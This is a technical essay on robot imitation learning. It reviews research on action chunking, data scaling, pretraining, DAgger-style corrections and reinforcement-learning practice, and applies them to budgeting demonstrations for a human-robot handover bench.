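In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) propose one remedy for stable systems and another for unstable ones.

For a stable system, the remedy is to execute action chunks. In the one-number example, a deviation grows by 80% over 12 steps if the policy makes its wrong response at every step, but shrinks to 28% of its size if the policy makes no response. With a real chunk, the deviation shrinks less than that because the motions still include the mistake from the last observation, but the mistake no longer compounds at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove that with chunks above a modest minimum length, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the training error however long the task lasts. The proof assumes that the planned motions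 are stable in the policy's own implicit model of the system, which ordinary training does not enforce.

This works only if the robot carries out the chunk. Predicting 12 motions and using only the first does not give the same protection. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task, with 100 demonstrations from a software expert and policies that received the exact state of the scene. Carrying out slightly longer chunks improved success sharply.

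Many robot arms meet the stability condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards its commanded position. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, doesn't meet it, and chunks ruined its performance.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues use software to add small random pushes to the motion while the demonstrator acts, but record the action the demonstrator intended. The pushes move x away from zero, so a wrong response to a deviation shows up as training error. The pushes also spread the data most in the directions where errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues mix these recordings with ordinary ones because noisy runs alone drift away from the normal path. For smooth systems, they prove that with this mix the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

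In simulated running tasks, adding noise worked about as well as DAgger, a method that repeatedly collects an expert's corrections on the policy's own runs. Recording the noisy motion as the correct action failed badly.

The expert in these experiments was software that responded instantly and consistently, but a person at the controls may react late to an unexpected push. Zhang and colleagues also warn that uniform noise may not suit delicate handling. At the bench, random pushes could be acceptable while the arm crosses empty space, but a team should record pushes near the hand with a dummy in the worker's place.

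### Does running open-loop help for this reason?

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues questioned whether compounding error is the main reason that robots do better with long execution horizons. They attribute the improvement to a difference in memory between people and policies. A person remembers how long they have been waiting and what they were about to do, while a typical policy receives only the latest one or two camera frames. The policy therefore cannot tell whether a pause has just begun or is nearly over, so it may keep waiting. Executing a long chunk of actions carries the robot through to the end of the pause.

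To test this, the researchers trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, meshing gears and doing kitchen chores. Every policy received two frames and predicted 15 motions, and they varied how many of those the robot carried out (the horizon). With human demonstrations, success on all four tasks followed the inverted U, rising and then falling as the horizon grew. With automated demonstrators that acted only on what the policy could also observe, success was highest at a horizon of 1 and generally fell as the horizon grew.

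They then added human-like habits to the table-leg program, including pauses and repeated attempts to line up the leg, and the inverted U came back. This is strong evidence that the demonstrator's memory matters, because only the demonstrator's behaviour had changed. The failures also fit this explanation. The robot hovered over the leg and lined up again and again without gripping it.

They also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best horizon was 4, so compounding error seemed to matter in that case. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best horizon only slightly. When the demonstrator had memory, three rounds of 40 corrections each did not noticeably change the best horizon.

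Finally, they gave the policies more frames. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best horizon was 6 when the policy received two frames, but only 1 or 2 when it received 16 or more. They repeated the comparison on a real two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle or slide a slip of paper into a tight bag. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Frames | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
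|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The improvement from 50% to 90% at a horizon of 2 on the pill task is unlikely to be chance. The best result with eight frames beats the best with two by only three trials in 20 for the pill and one in 20 for the paper, which could easily be chance. So the robot tests support the claim that a longer memory makes short horizons usable, but they don't establish that it raises the best achievable success rate. The drop at 12 frames fits the simulations, where frames beyond the useful number made the task harder to learn from the same data.

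These results conflict with the tool-hanging experiment, in which chunks helped although the expert was memoryless. Zeng and colleagues suggest that chunks helped there because the dataset was small, and that discarding the expert's failed runs may also have made the remaining ones look as if they depended on memory. The first explanation agrees with their own result at 100 demonstrations. Both teams could be right if compounding error matters most when demonstrations are few and the demonstrator's memory matters most once there are a few hundred.

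Lazzati and colleagues, also in August 2026, separated the two effects in another way. They built a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy, so the delay should not help if chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the single-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of runs, the chunked policy in 89.2% and the delayed policy in 94.0%.

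Old observations may help for two reasons. An earlier observation comes from before the policy's latest errors, so it looks more like the demonstrations. It also helps the policy reproduce pauses. In one task, the demonstrator paused briefly at a drawer handle before pulling, and the single-step policy's prediction error jumped at that point while the delayed policy's did not.

In smooth systems without randomness, chunked and delayed policies have the same proven limit on error growth. Over H steps, the worst-case factor falls from 2ᴴ for a single-step policy to (k + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ, where k is the chunk length or delay. With 100 steps and k = 10, the factor is still 26 billion, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size on a real robot.

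Delay explained only part of the chunked policy's advantage over the single-step policy. On the same kind of tool-hanging task Zhang and colleagues used, the single-step policy succeeded in 28.0% of runs, the delayed policy in 51.6% and the chunked policy in 75.2%. When Lazzati and colleagues used the chunked policy's predictions but chose a random delay at each step, success reached 71.8%. They conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from combining several predictors, each of which learned to predict from an observation of a different age.

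Both August papers conclude that demonstrators' memory matters, but they differ on how much compounding error matters. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across tasks between how much demonstrators seemed to rely on memory and how much chunks helped, which leaves a larger role for compounding error. LIBERO-90 has only 50 demonstrations per task, fewer than the number at which Zeng and colleagues found that compounding error played a smaller role.

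The choice of memory length and execution horizon matters for work near people because action chunks and delays both make the robot act on old camera images. A longer memory with a short horizon lets the arm respond sooner when a hand moves. Zeng and colleagues recommend trying four to eight frames with correspondingly shorter horizons. Changing the number of frames requires retraining, but a team can test several execution horizons on an existing policy. In bench tests, the team should count completed handovers at each horizon and measure how far the arm travels after the worker pulls a hand away.

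## How many demonstrations a task needs

Published figures for how much data a robot needs range from a single demonstration to tens of thousands of hours. They differ so widely partly because they count different things:

- *Hours of pretraining* count recordings of other tasks, often from other robots or from people working without a robot.
- *Demonstrations of the task* count recordings of the job the robot will do.
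- *Coverage* is the number of different places and objects that appear in those demonstrations.

A team could record 1,600 handovers of one screwdriver to one worker, or spread the same number over 32 combinations of worker and tool, which would give 32 times the coverage.

### Adding places and objects

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld UMI grippers and ran the trained policies more than 15,000 times on real robots. They studied two tasks in detail. In one, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad so that the mouse faces forward, and sometimes has to push the mouse straight first.

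For each task, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in every place. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these place-object pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the recordings for each pair. They tested the policies in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the researchers scaled the total so that a perfect score is 1. They ran competing policies in random order from identical starting positions to limit the effect of a tester's expectations.

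The gap between a policy's score and 1 shrank as the number of pairs, N, grew. The fitted curves are:

- pouring water: gap = 1.07 × N^(−0.58)
- placing the mouse: gap = 1.26 × N^(−0.68)

A curve of this shape is a *power law*, which means that each doubling of N removes the same share of the gap, here a little over a third on average. Halving the gap takes about three times as many pairs. Lin and colleagues also varied the objects alone and the places alone, and found that new objects were easier for the policy than new places. With eight training objects, the policy scored above 0.8 on both tasks with objects it had never seen.

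The curves are only good enough for rough planning. Each is a line through six points, based on the assumption that the gap can keep shrinking towards zero forever. At 32 pairs the formulas give scores of 0.86 and 0.88, while Lin and colleagues report 0.92 and 0.93 for their finished policies. They extrapolate that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach 0.99, and leave this for someone else to check.

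### When more of the same stops helping

Adding demonstrations in the same places raised scores quickly at first, but the scores then levelled off and followed no clear power law. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, they stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. In a larger dataset, with 16 places, four objects in each and over 6,400 demonstrations, scores levelled off at 800 demonstrations.

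Recording several objects in each place helped only when there were few places. In a single place, going from one bottle to four raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36. With 16 places, the score was 0.74 with one bottle per place and 0.73 with four.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in 32 places, with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per place. They tried this on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people recorded the data in one afternoon, and in new places the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials with towels and 90% with chargers. Success rates varied a lot between places. The standard deviation for towels was 17 percentage points, although five trials per place is too few to tell how much of that was luck.

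The figure of 50 may not hold for other tasks. Lin and colleagues expect tasks that need more dexterity to take more demonstrations. The figure also depends on pretraining. Although they trained each policy for only one task, the part of the network that processes images started from DINOv2, a model already trained on a large collection of ordinary pictures. When they instead trained an image network of the same size from scratch on robot data, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

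The robot at the invented bench never changes rooms, so the closest equivalent to a new place is a new worker, tray layout or lamp. No person reached for the bottle in Lin and colleagues' tests, so we can't tell from their results whether scores improve in the same way with the number of workers. Still, An and colleagues' robot usually failed with an unfamiliar partner, so recording every demonstration with the same two workers would be risky.

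### Choosing what to record next

A team that can record another 100 demonstrations must choose between adding more gloves, tray layouts or kinds of lighting. A *factored scaling curve* can help by showing how a policy's performance changes with the number of demonstrations that vary one factor, while the rest of the training data stays the same.

Suppose the team has a basic dataset plus three blocks of 60 recordings each, one block per factor. To draw the curve for gloves, it trains policies on everything outside the glove block plus 0, 20, 40 or all 60 of the glove recordings. It does the same for the other two blocks and tests every policy on the same mixture of conditions. The failure rates below are invented.

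| Recordings used from the block | Gloves | Tray layouts | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| 40 | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three curves end with the full dataset, so the bottom row is a single policy and the whole table takes ten training runs. The last 20 glove recordings reduced failures by four points, the last 20 tray recordings by two, and the last 20 lighting recordings by nothing measurable. Most of the next 100 recordings should therefore show gloves. A more careful method fits a power law to each column and uses it to predict the effect of the next batch.

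The team can also draw a curve for a pair of factors, using recordings in which both change. For example, the policy may track dark gloves in good light and bare hands in dim light, but fail to track dark gloves in dim light. However, the curves only rank factors that somebody thought to list, so there is no curve for wrist braces if no one recorded a worker wearing one.

Testing ten policies on a robot takes the most work. It takes less work to set some recordings aside and measure how well each policy predicts the demonstrator's actions in them. Lin and colleagues found that this prediction error often did not match real performance, so the team should first test a few policies on the robot and check that their ranking by prediction error is the same as their ranking by the robot's results.

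### What pretraining adds

In all of these experiments the robot learned from recordings of its own task. To see what recordings of other tasks contribute, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, kept the task demonstrations fixed and varied the hours of human video used for pretraining. They gave the robot 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid with a syringe, and 20 of rolling up a shirt. The robot's average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. These scores include credit for partial progress, so they are not the share of attempts the robot finished.

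They also measured how well each model predicted people's wrist and finger motions in videos kept out of training. The average squared error, L, followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where ln is the natural logarithm and D is the amount of video. Each doubling of D lowers the error by about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but that would make the error negative above roughly 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a square. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, giving 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The five measured points fall almost exactly on this line, and a lower error went with better performance on the robot. This is a more encouraging result for prediction error than Lin and colleagues', but it compares five versions of one model that differ only in their pretraining.

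In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi's team ran a similar experiment, pretraining a model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of recordings from UMI grippers. On the two smaller shares, the error on unseen recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign of *overfitting*, in which a model learns details of its training recordings that don't apply elsewhere. The team then gave every version the same further training on robot data and tested it in unfamiliar rooms on four tasks that had appeared in that data. Without any pretraining on motion, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on the smallest share raised this to 53%, despite the overfitting, and pretraining on all the recordings raised it to 75%. Going from half the data to all of it added only six points.

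*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) comes closer than either experiment to showing whether enough pretraining could make task demonstrations unnecessary. The model first predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then computes the motion needed to produce that change. The team tested it on 100 short tasks with no fine-tuning and no demonstrations recorded for the test. The scenes, lighting and individual objects were new to the model. Each robot attempted each task ten times.

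| Hours in the last training stage | Success on G1-OP | Success on G2-90D |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The G1-OP robot supplied more than half of the data for this stage and the G2-90D less than 2%, so the G2-90D evidently benefited from recordings of other robots. The 300-hour model was trained on much more than 300 hours in total, though, because all four versions started from parts that AgiBot had already pretrained, one on 39,000 hours of video and another on 32,000 hours of robot motion. A hundred times more data reduced the G1-OP's failure rate by only a third, from 82.9% to 55.9%, which is a slower improvement than Lin and colleagues' curves show.

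Hours of data and success rates both varied across skills. Across 19 groups of skills, having ten times more recordings of a skill was associated with about seven times better odds of success, enough to raise a 20% success rate to a little over 60%. This may be partly because easy skills are easier to record and so have more hours of data. Passing an object from one of the robot's hands to the other had 591 hours and succeeded 70% of the time. Straightening objects had 511 hours. The three smaller models always failed at it, but the largest succeeded 30% of the time, so a flat curve on a small dataset does not prove that more data won't help. Zipping things up had 16 hours and failed in all 240 attempts across both robots.

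### How much task data pretraining saves

To measure how many demonstrations pretraining saves, a team needs two curves of success rate against number of demonstrations, one for a pretrained policy and one for a policy trained from scratch. If the pretrained policy reaches 80% success with 100 demonstrations and the other needs 400, pretraining has saved 300 demonstrations, or three quarters. Comparing the two policies at 100 demonstrations each shows how much better the pretrained policy is, but the team can't convert that difference in success into a number of demonstrations without knowing the shape of the curves.

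In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025, published in *Science Robotics* in 2026), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained for one task each. The people running the tests did not know which policy controlled the robot, and the order of the tests was random. Barreiros and colleagues found that pretraining made the policies more successful and more robust. It also let them teach the robot complex new tasks with "a fraction of the data" that the single-task policies needed. Performance rose predictably as the pretraining data grew in size and variety.

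Their abstract does not give the fraction, and it would be a mistake to apply a figure from Toyota's tasks to a different job. The saving in demonstrations depends on how closely the pretraining resembles the new task and on the success rate at which the two curves are compared. A team planning to record many demonstrations can estimate its own saving by training both kinds of policy on the first 50, 100 and 200 before recording the rest.

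Xiaomi compared its model with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on four tasks that it had kept out of its own robot data, including loading laundry and refilling a printer. After fine-tuning on the same 36 hours of recordings of these tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 trials (75%) and π0.5 in 16 (40%), with ten trials per task. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the models also differ in design and training method, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from Xiaomi's extra hours of pretraining data.

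Nine hours of recordings per task can contain many demonstrations if the task is short. If a handover lasts ten seconds, nine hours contain 3,240 of them.

Except for Lin and colleagues' study, all of this evidence comes from organisations testing their own models. Toyota's blind trials guard against testers favouring the company's own model, but the choice of tasks can still favour a developer's model even when every trial is scored honestly.

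### General-purpose robot models

Some recent models need very few demonstrations on the robot itself. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a robot learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and scored 0.88. The policy also learned from 100 recordings of a person folding shirts, filmed from matching viewpoints, and from earlier training that included both people and robots folding things. The method failed without either the large-scale video pretraining or the smaller set of matched human and robot recordings.

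Even Google DeepMind's models, which are among the most capable, learn from demonstrations. When the company introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, it had trained the model specifically for every task in its launch video, using teleoperation, video and simulation, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples, according to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*. That is far fewer than the 1,600 demonstrations in Lin and colleagues' recipe, but the examples are for adapting a model that already knows many tasks to a different machine.

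Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon model turns a scene recorded by cameras into thousands of simulated trials, which engineers combine with real demonstrations. Humanoid robots running the new model worked in two Mercedes-Benz factories, taking loose parts from bins and arranging them in trays in the order each car needed. The companies report that the robots succeeded 96% of the time after a few weeks of additional training.

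This task resembles the robot's part of the bench job, except that the part goes into a tray instead of a person's hand. At the same 96% success rate, 16 of the bench's 400 handovers would fail every shift. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that the remaining 4% would be difficult to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. He had also said in July that robots still learn much less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one mistake, as XYZ.pl's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reported.

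A team equipping a bench can now start with a general-purpose model and a few hundred recordings, and find out sooner which conditions still cause failures. It then needs recordings of its own workers and tools, which don't come with a general-purpose model.

### A budget for the bench

To plan the recordings, define a *setup* as one worker with one tool, one tray layout and one kind of lighting. Suppose the team records 50 handovers in each of eight setups, 400 in total, and the policy then fails in 20% of handovers with new workers and tools. If the failure rate falls as a power of the number of setups N, then

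failure rate = c × N^(−a)

where c is a constant and a is the steepness of the curve. To halve the failure rate, the team must multiply N by 2^(1/a). If a is 0.5, that is 4 times as many setups. If a is 0.3, it is about 10 times as many.

The table assumes one recording a minute, including the time to put the bolt back.

| Target failure rate | Setups if a = 0.5 | Recording hours | Setups if a = 0.3 | Recording hours |
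|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (today) | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 10% | 32 | 27 | 81 | 67 |
| 5% | 128 | 107 | 813 | 677 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 2,667 | 174,000 | 145,000 |

Each hour of recording takes three people, so reaching 10% on the steeper curve takes 80 person-hours, or two working weeks for one person. It also takes 32 setups with 50 demonstrations in each, the same size as the dataset Lin and colleagues recommend. Reaching 1% by recording alone is not feasible on either curve, because it would take thousands of distinct setups, which no factory has. Long before recording that much, the team would do better to collect corrections on the policy's own mistakes or change the job, for example by fixing the tray in place.

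The budget depends heavily on the exponent a, which is hard to estimate from a small pilot. The team can estimate it by training one policy on four of the setups and another on all eight. If the failure rates are 28% and 20%, a is about 0.5. If they are 25% and 20%, a is about 0.3. In 100 test runs, the difference between 28 and 25 failures could easily be luck, yet it changes the number of setups needed for a 5% failure rate from 128 to 813. Testing more dataset sizes and running more tests would narrow the estimate. With only two amounts, such as 20 and 60 demonstrations of a handover, the team can't tell whether the curve is about to flatten. An exponent of 0.5 looks reasonable for simple tasks given Lin and colleagues' exponents for pairs, 0.58 and 0.68, but those are based on partial scores and robots working alone.

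The same arithmetic shows why pretraining can save so much data. Suppose a pretrained model fails half as often as an untrained one at every value of N. It then needs a quarter as many setups to reach a given failure rate if a is 0.5, and a tenth as many if a is 0.3, because the curve is shallower.

N must be the number of setups. If the team records 200 handovers in each of its original eight setups, it will have as many demonstrations as under the 32-setup plan, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it should expect little improvement beyond the first 50 in each setup.

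### Rare, dangerous cases

An average failure rate mostly measures common failures. Suppose the worker's other hand is resting between the tray and the open palm in one of every 1,000 handovers. At 400 handovers a shift, this happens about twice in a five-shift week. A policy that hit the hand every time could still succeed in 99.9% of handovers, and fixing the fault would raise its success rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

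Lowering the average failure rate may not reduce the dangerous failures. If the policy fails in 5% of handovers, including 0.1% in which the robot hits the worker's hand, the team could halve the total to 2.5% by preventing dropped bolts alone, and the robot would still hit the worker as often as before. AgiBot's results show something similar in harmless tasks. The G1-OP's average success rate rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, but at the end it still had no success in 24 of the 100 tasks.

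Ordinary recording also collects rare cases inefficiently. In 1,600 handovers, the resting hand would appear 1.6 times on average, with a 20% chance of not appearing at all. Collecting 50 examples would take about 50,000 handovers, but the team could stage 50 in a morning with a dummy hand and a blunt tool.

The budget should therefore list dangerous cases separately, each with its own number of staged recordings and its own test results. People who know the job need to write that list, because the recordings don't include hazards that never occurred while they were being made. Staged recordings can also fail to capture how people move their hands when they are really startled.

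More recordings also can't make up for a missing sensor. If the gripper hides the worker's fingers from both cameras, the policy can learn to stop, but only if someone demonstrates stopping. To keep working safely, the robot would need another camera or a sensor that detects the hand.

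## Improving the policy with corrections and practice

Suppose the first policy at the bench completes 80% of its handovers. Another hundred demonstrations would mostly repeat what it already does well, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into the situations where the policy fails. The team can instead run the robot, see where it goes wrong and record what a person would have done in those situations (*correction data*). The team can also let the robot practise and learn from which attempts succeed.

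### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard method for using corrections. They called it *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the policy and save the situations it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of those situations.
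4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train again on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can choose some of the actions during a run, because a poor first policy acting alone may fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from a person's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, adding one lap of data per round, the policy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data never showed what to do when pressed against one.

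### When errors grow only in proportion to the task

Behaviour cloning has a worst case that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for a policy that has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

As before, J is the expected total cost, π* is the expert and T is the number of steps. ε is now the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

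The formula comes from handing the robot control one step at a time. If the robot controls the first 11 steps instead of the first 10, and the expert does the rest, the only change is who chooses the 11th action. The robot gets that action wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action adds at most u, so the extra step adds at most uε on average. Going from no steps to all T therefore adds at most uTε.

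The bound is therefore linear only if u stays small, meaning the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps. Over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, a u of 5 gives a bound of 0.5. If a mistake can spoil the rest of the task, u is 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for behaviour cloning. At the bench, an expert can quickly recover from a bolt dropped in the tray but cannot undo a cut, so DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the most serious mistakes.

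The proof that DAgger finds such a policy also assumes that the training objective is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks, and that the number of rounds grows roughly with u × T. Real projects run far fewer rounds. Like the quadratic bound, this bound is hard to apply to continuous motion.

### Letting a person take over

Step 3 is awkward for people because the expert has to keep giving steering commands while the robot does something else. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that people steer by watching the effect of what they do. Without that feedback, or when control switches at random between the person and the robot, the controls seem to lag and people start to overcorrect. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly from memory, so the same expert may give two different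 answers for the same situation.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the robot runs until the person sees it getting into trouble. The person then takes full control, steers it to a safe situation and hands control back. Only the person's actions during these interventions go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a driving task that involved weaving between parked cars. They started with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy took more of the control.

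This approach requires a lot of attention. Researchers often report an *intervention rate*, the share of time during which the person steers, but someone who steers for 5% of a run still has to watch the other 95%. Software can instead decide when to call for help. One way is to train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as doubt. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a warning threshold, though they used it only to assess the finished policy. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses novelty and risk to decide when to request help, and keeps the requests within a budget. Neither method removes the need for a supervisor when the robot is near people, because networks trained on the same recordings can agree on the same mistake.

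The team should log who was in control at every moment, what the robot did just before a person took over, and whether the attempt could still have succeeded. As with staged recoveries, behaviour cloning should copy only the person's corrective actions.

Human corrections are not always good examples. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people taking over a humanoid robot often act hesitantly or wrongly. *BEE* (2026) finds that corrections are consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others. For example, people might all lift the gripper to the same height but shift it sideways by different amounts. BEE keeps the policy close to the human correction in the consistent directions and lets it explore in the others. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods given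 the same amount of new data.

### Practising with a reward

A policy that only copies corrections can't learn from attempts in which nobody stepped in. Reinforcement learning can use those attempts, and starting from demonstrations avoids most of the blind trial and error. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an influential system that takes this approach.

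They first trained a program to recognise success from about 200 camera images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which took around five minutes to collect. The program gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After 20–30 demonstrations, the robot started practising, and a person with a 3D mouse took over when it got stuck. A second network, the *critic*, learned to estimate how much reward would follow each action. Half of each training batch came from the person's demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the practice runs.

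The critic discounts later rewards. If the discount is 1% per step, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 times as much, so the policy learns to work faster than its teacher. Luo and colleagues also warn against long rescues that carry the robot all the way to success, because the critic may credit the success to the robot's earlier mistakes.

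They compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers, and ran 100 test trials per task.

| Task | Hours of practice | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Passing an object between two robot arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 → 13.6 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
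| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |

Corrections mattered a great deal. When Luo and colleagues gave the system 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot failed every attempt at both tasks.

A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 12 failures in a shift of 400 handovers. Each policy also learned only one task in one setup, and the handover was between two robot arms, with no human hand involved.

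Newer methods need less practice. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 20 demonstrations and reached 90% success on each of five tasks, including plug insertion and gear assembly, after 18–63 minutes of active training. Final success rates were 91.7–100%. The method learns which actions are close to what people did in a given situation, lets the policy search freely among them, and pulls it back when it strays outside them. This should make practice less erratic, but an action close to a human one is not necessarily safe.

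### Practice for a large pretrained model

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a VLA at Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts the task many times, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over. A separate network then learns to estimate how many steps remain in the task.

These estimates show which actions helped. If the network estimates 200 steps remaining at one moment and 120 50 steps later, the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, an *advantage* of +30. The team marks actions with a high enough advantage as positive and the rest as negative, then trains the VLA on all of them with the mark as an extra input. In use, the robot always receives the positive mark, so it produces the kind of action that was marked positive in training. Human corrections are always marked positive, which is reasonable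 only if the corrections are good.

The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. Amin and colleagues count attempts instead of hours, but if each box attempt took the full ten minutes allowed in tests, one round would take 160 robot-hours.

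Practice can also remove a specific fault. In one test, the shirt started in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97% without new demonstrations, but the team had to know about the fault and set up the starting position that caused it.

### Generating demonstrations

A team can use a simulator to turn a few real demonstrations into many examples. Suppose the operator grips a bolt 30 cm from the arm's base, and the team wants an example with the bolt at 24 cm. Software splits the recording into parts, such as gripping and carrying, and shifts the gripping part by 6 cm so that the gripper keeps the same position relative to the bolt. It then joins the parts with a new connecting motion, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it if the grip succeeds. If the operator makes 20 recordings in 20 minutes and each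 produces 50 usable variations, the team has 1,000 examples. The team also needs time to build the simulated bench.

The variations cover only changes that someone chose to program, and they all use the original demonstrators' technique. The success check also depends on the friction set in the simulator, so the dataset may include grips that would slip on a real bolt.

Simulating the handover is riskier than simulating the pick from the tray, so it is more sensible to generate variations of the pick. If the simulated palm is moved 10 cm and the robot's path is shifted to match, the new example is realistic only if the worker would have reacted the same way to an arm approaching from a different direction, and the recording contains no evidence of that.

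Some teams let the policy practice in a *world model*, a network trained to predict what will happen after an action. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. However, Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit a world model's errors to earn reward it would not earn in reality. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a bolt sticks to an open palm, the policy would earn reward for letting go early. An improvement therefore counts only if it also appears in tests on the real robot, as it did in *Achieve What You Imagined*.

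### What the options cost at the bench

The hours below are rough estimates that again assume one run a minute and three people for demonstrations. The other real runs use a dummy hand in place of the partner.

| Option | Work | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | 50 in each of 24 new setups, three people | 60 |
| Corrections | 180 takeovers in 1,200 runs, two people | 40 |
| Practice as in HIL-SERL | 2.5 hours in each of eight setups, two people | 40 |
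| Practice as in π∗0.6 | Two rounds of 600 runs with one person and 360 with two | 44 |
| Generated tray variations | 40 hours to build the simulation, 3 to check on the robot | 43 |

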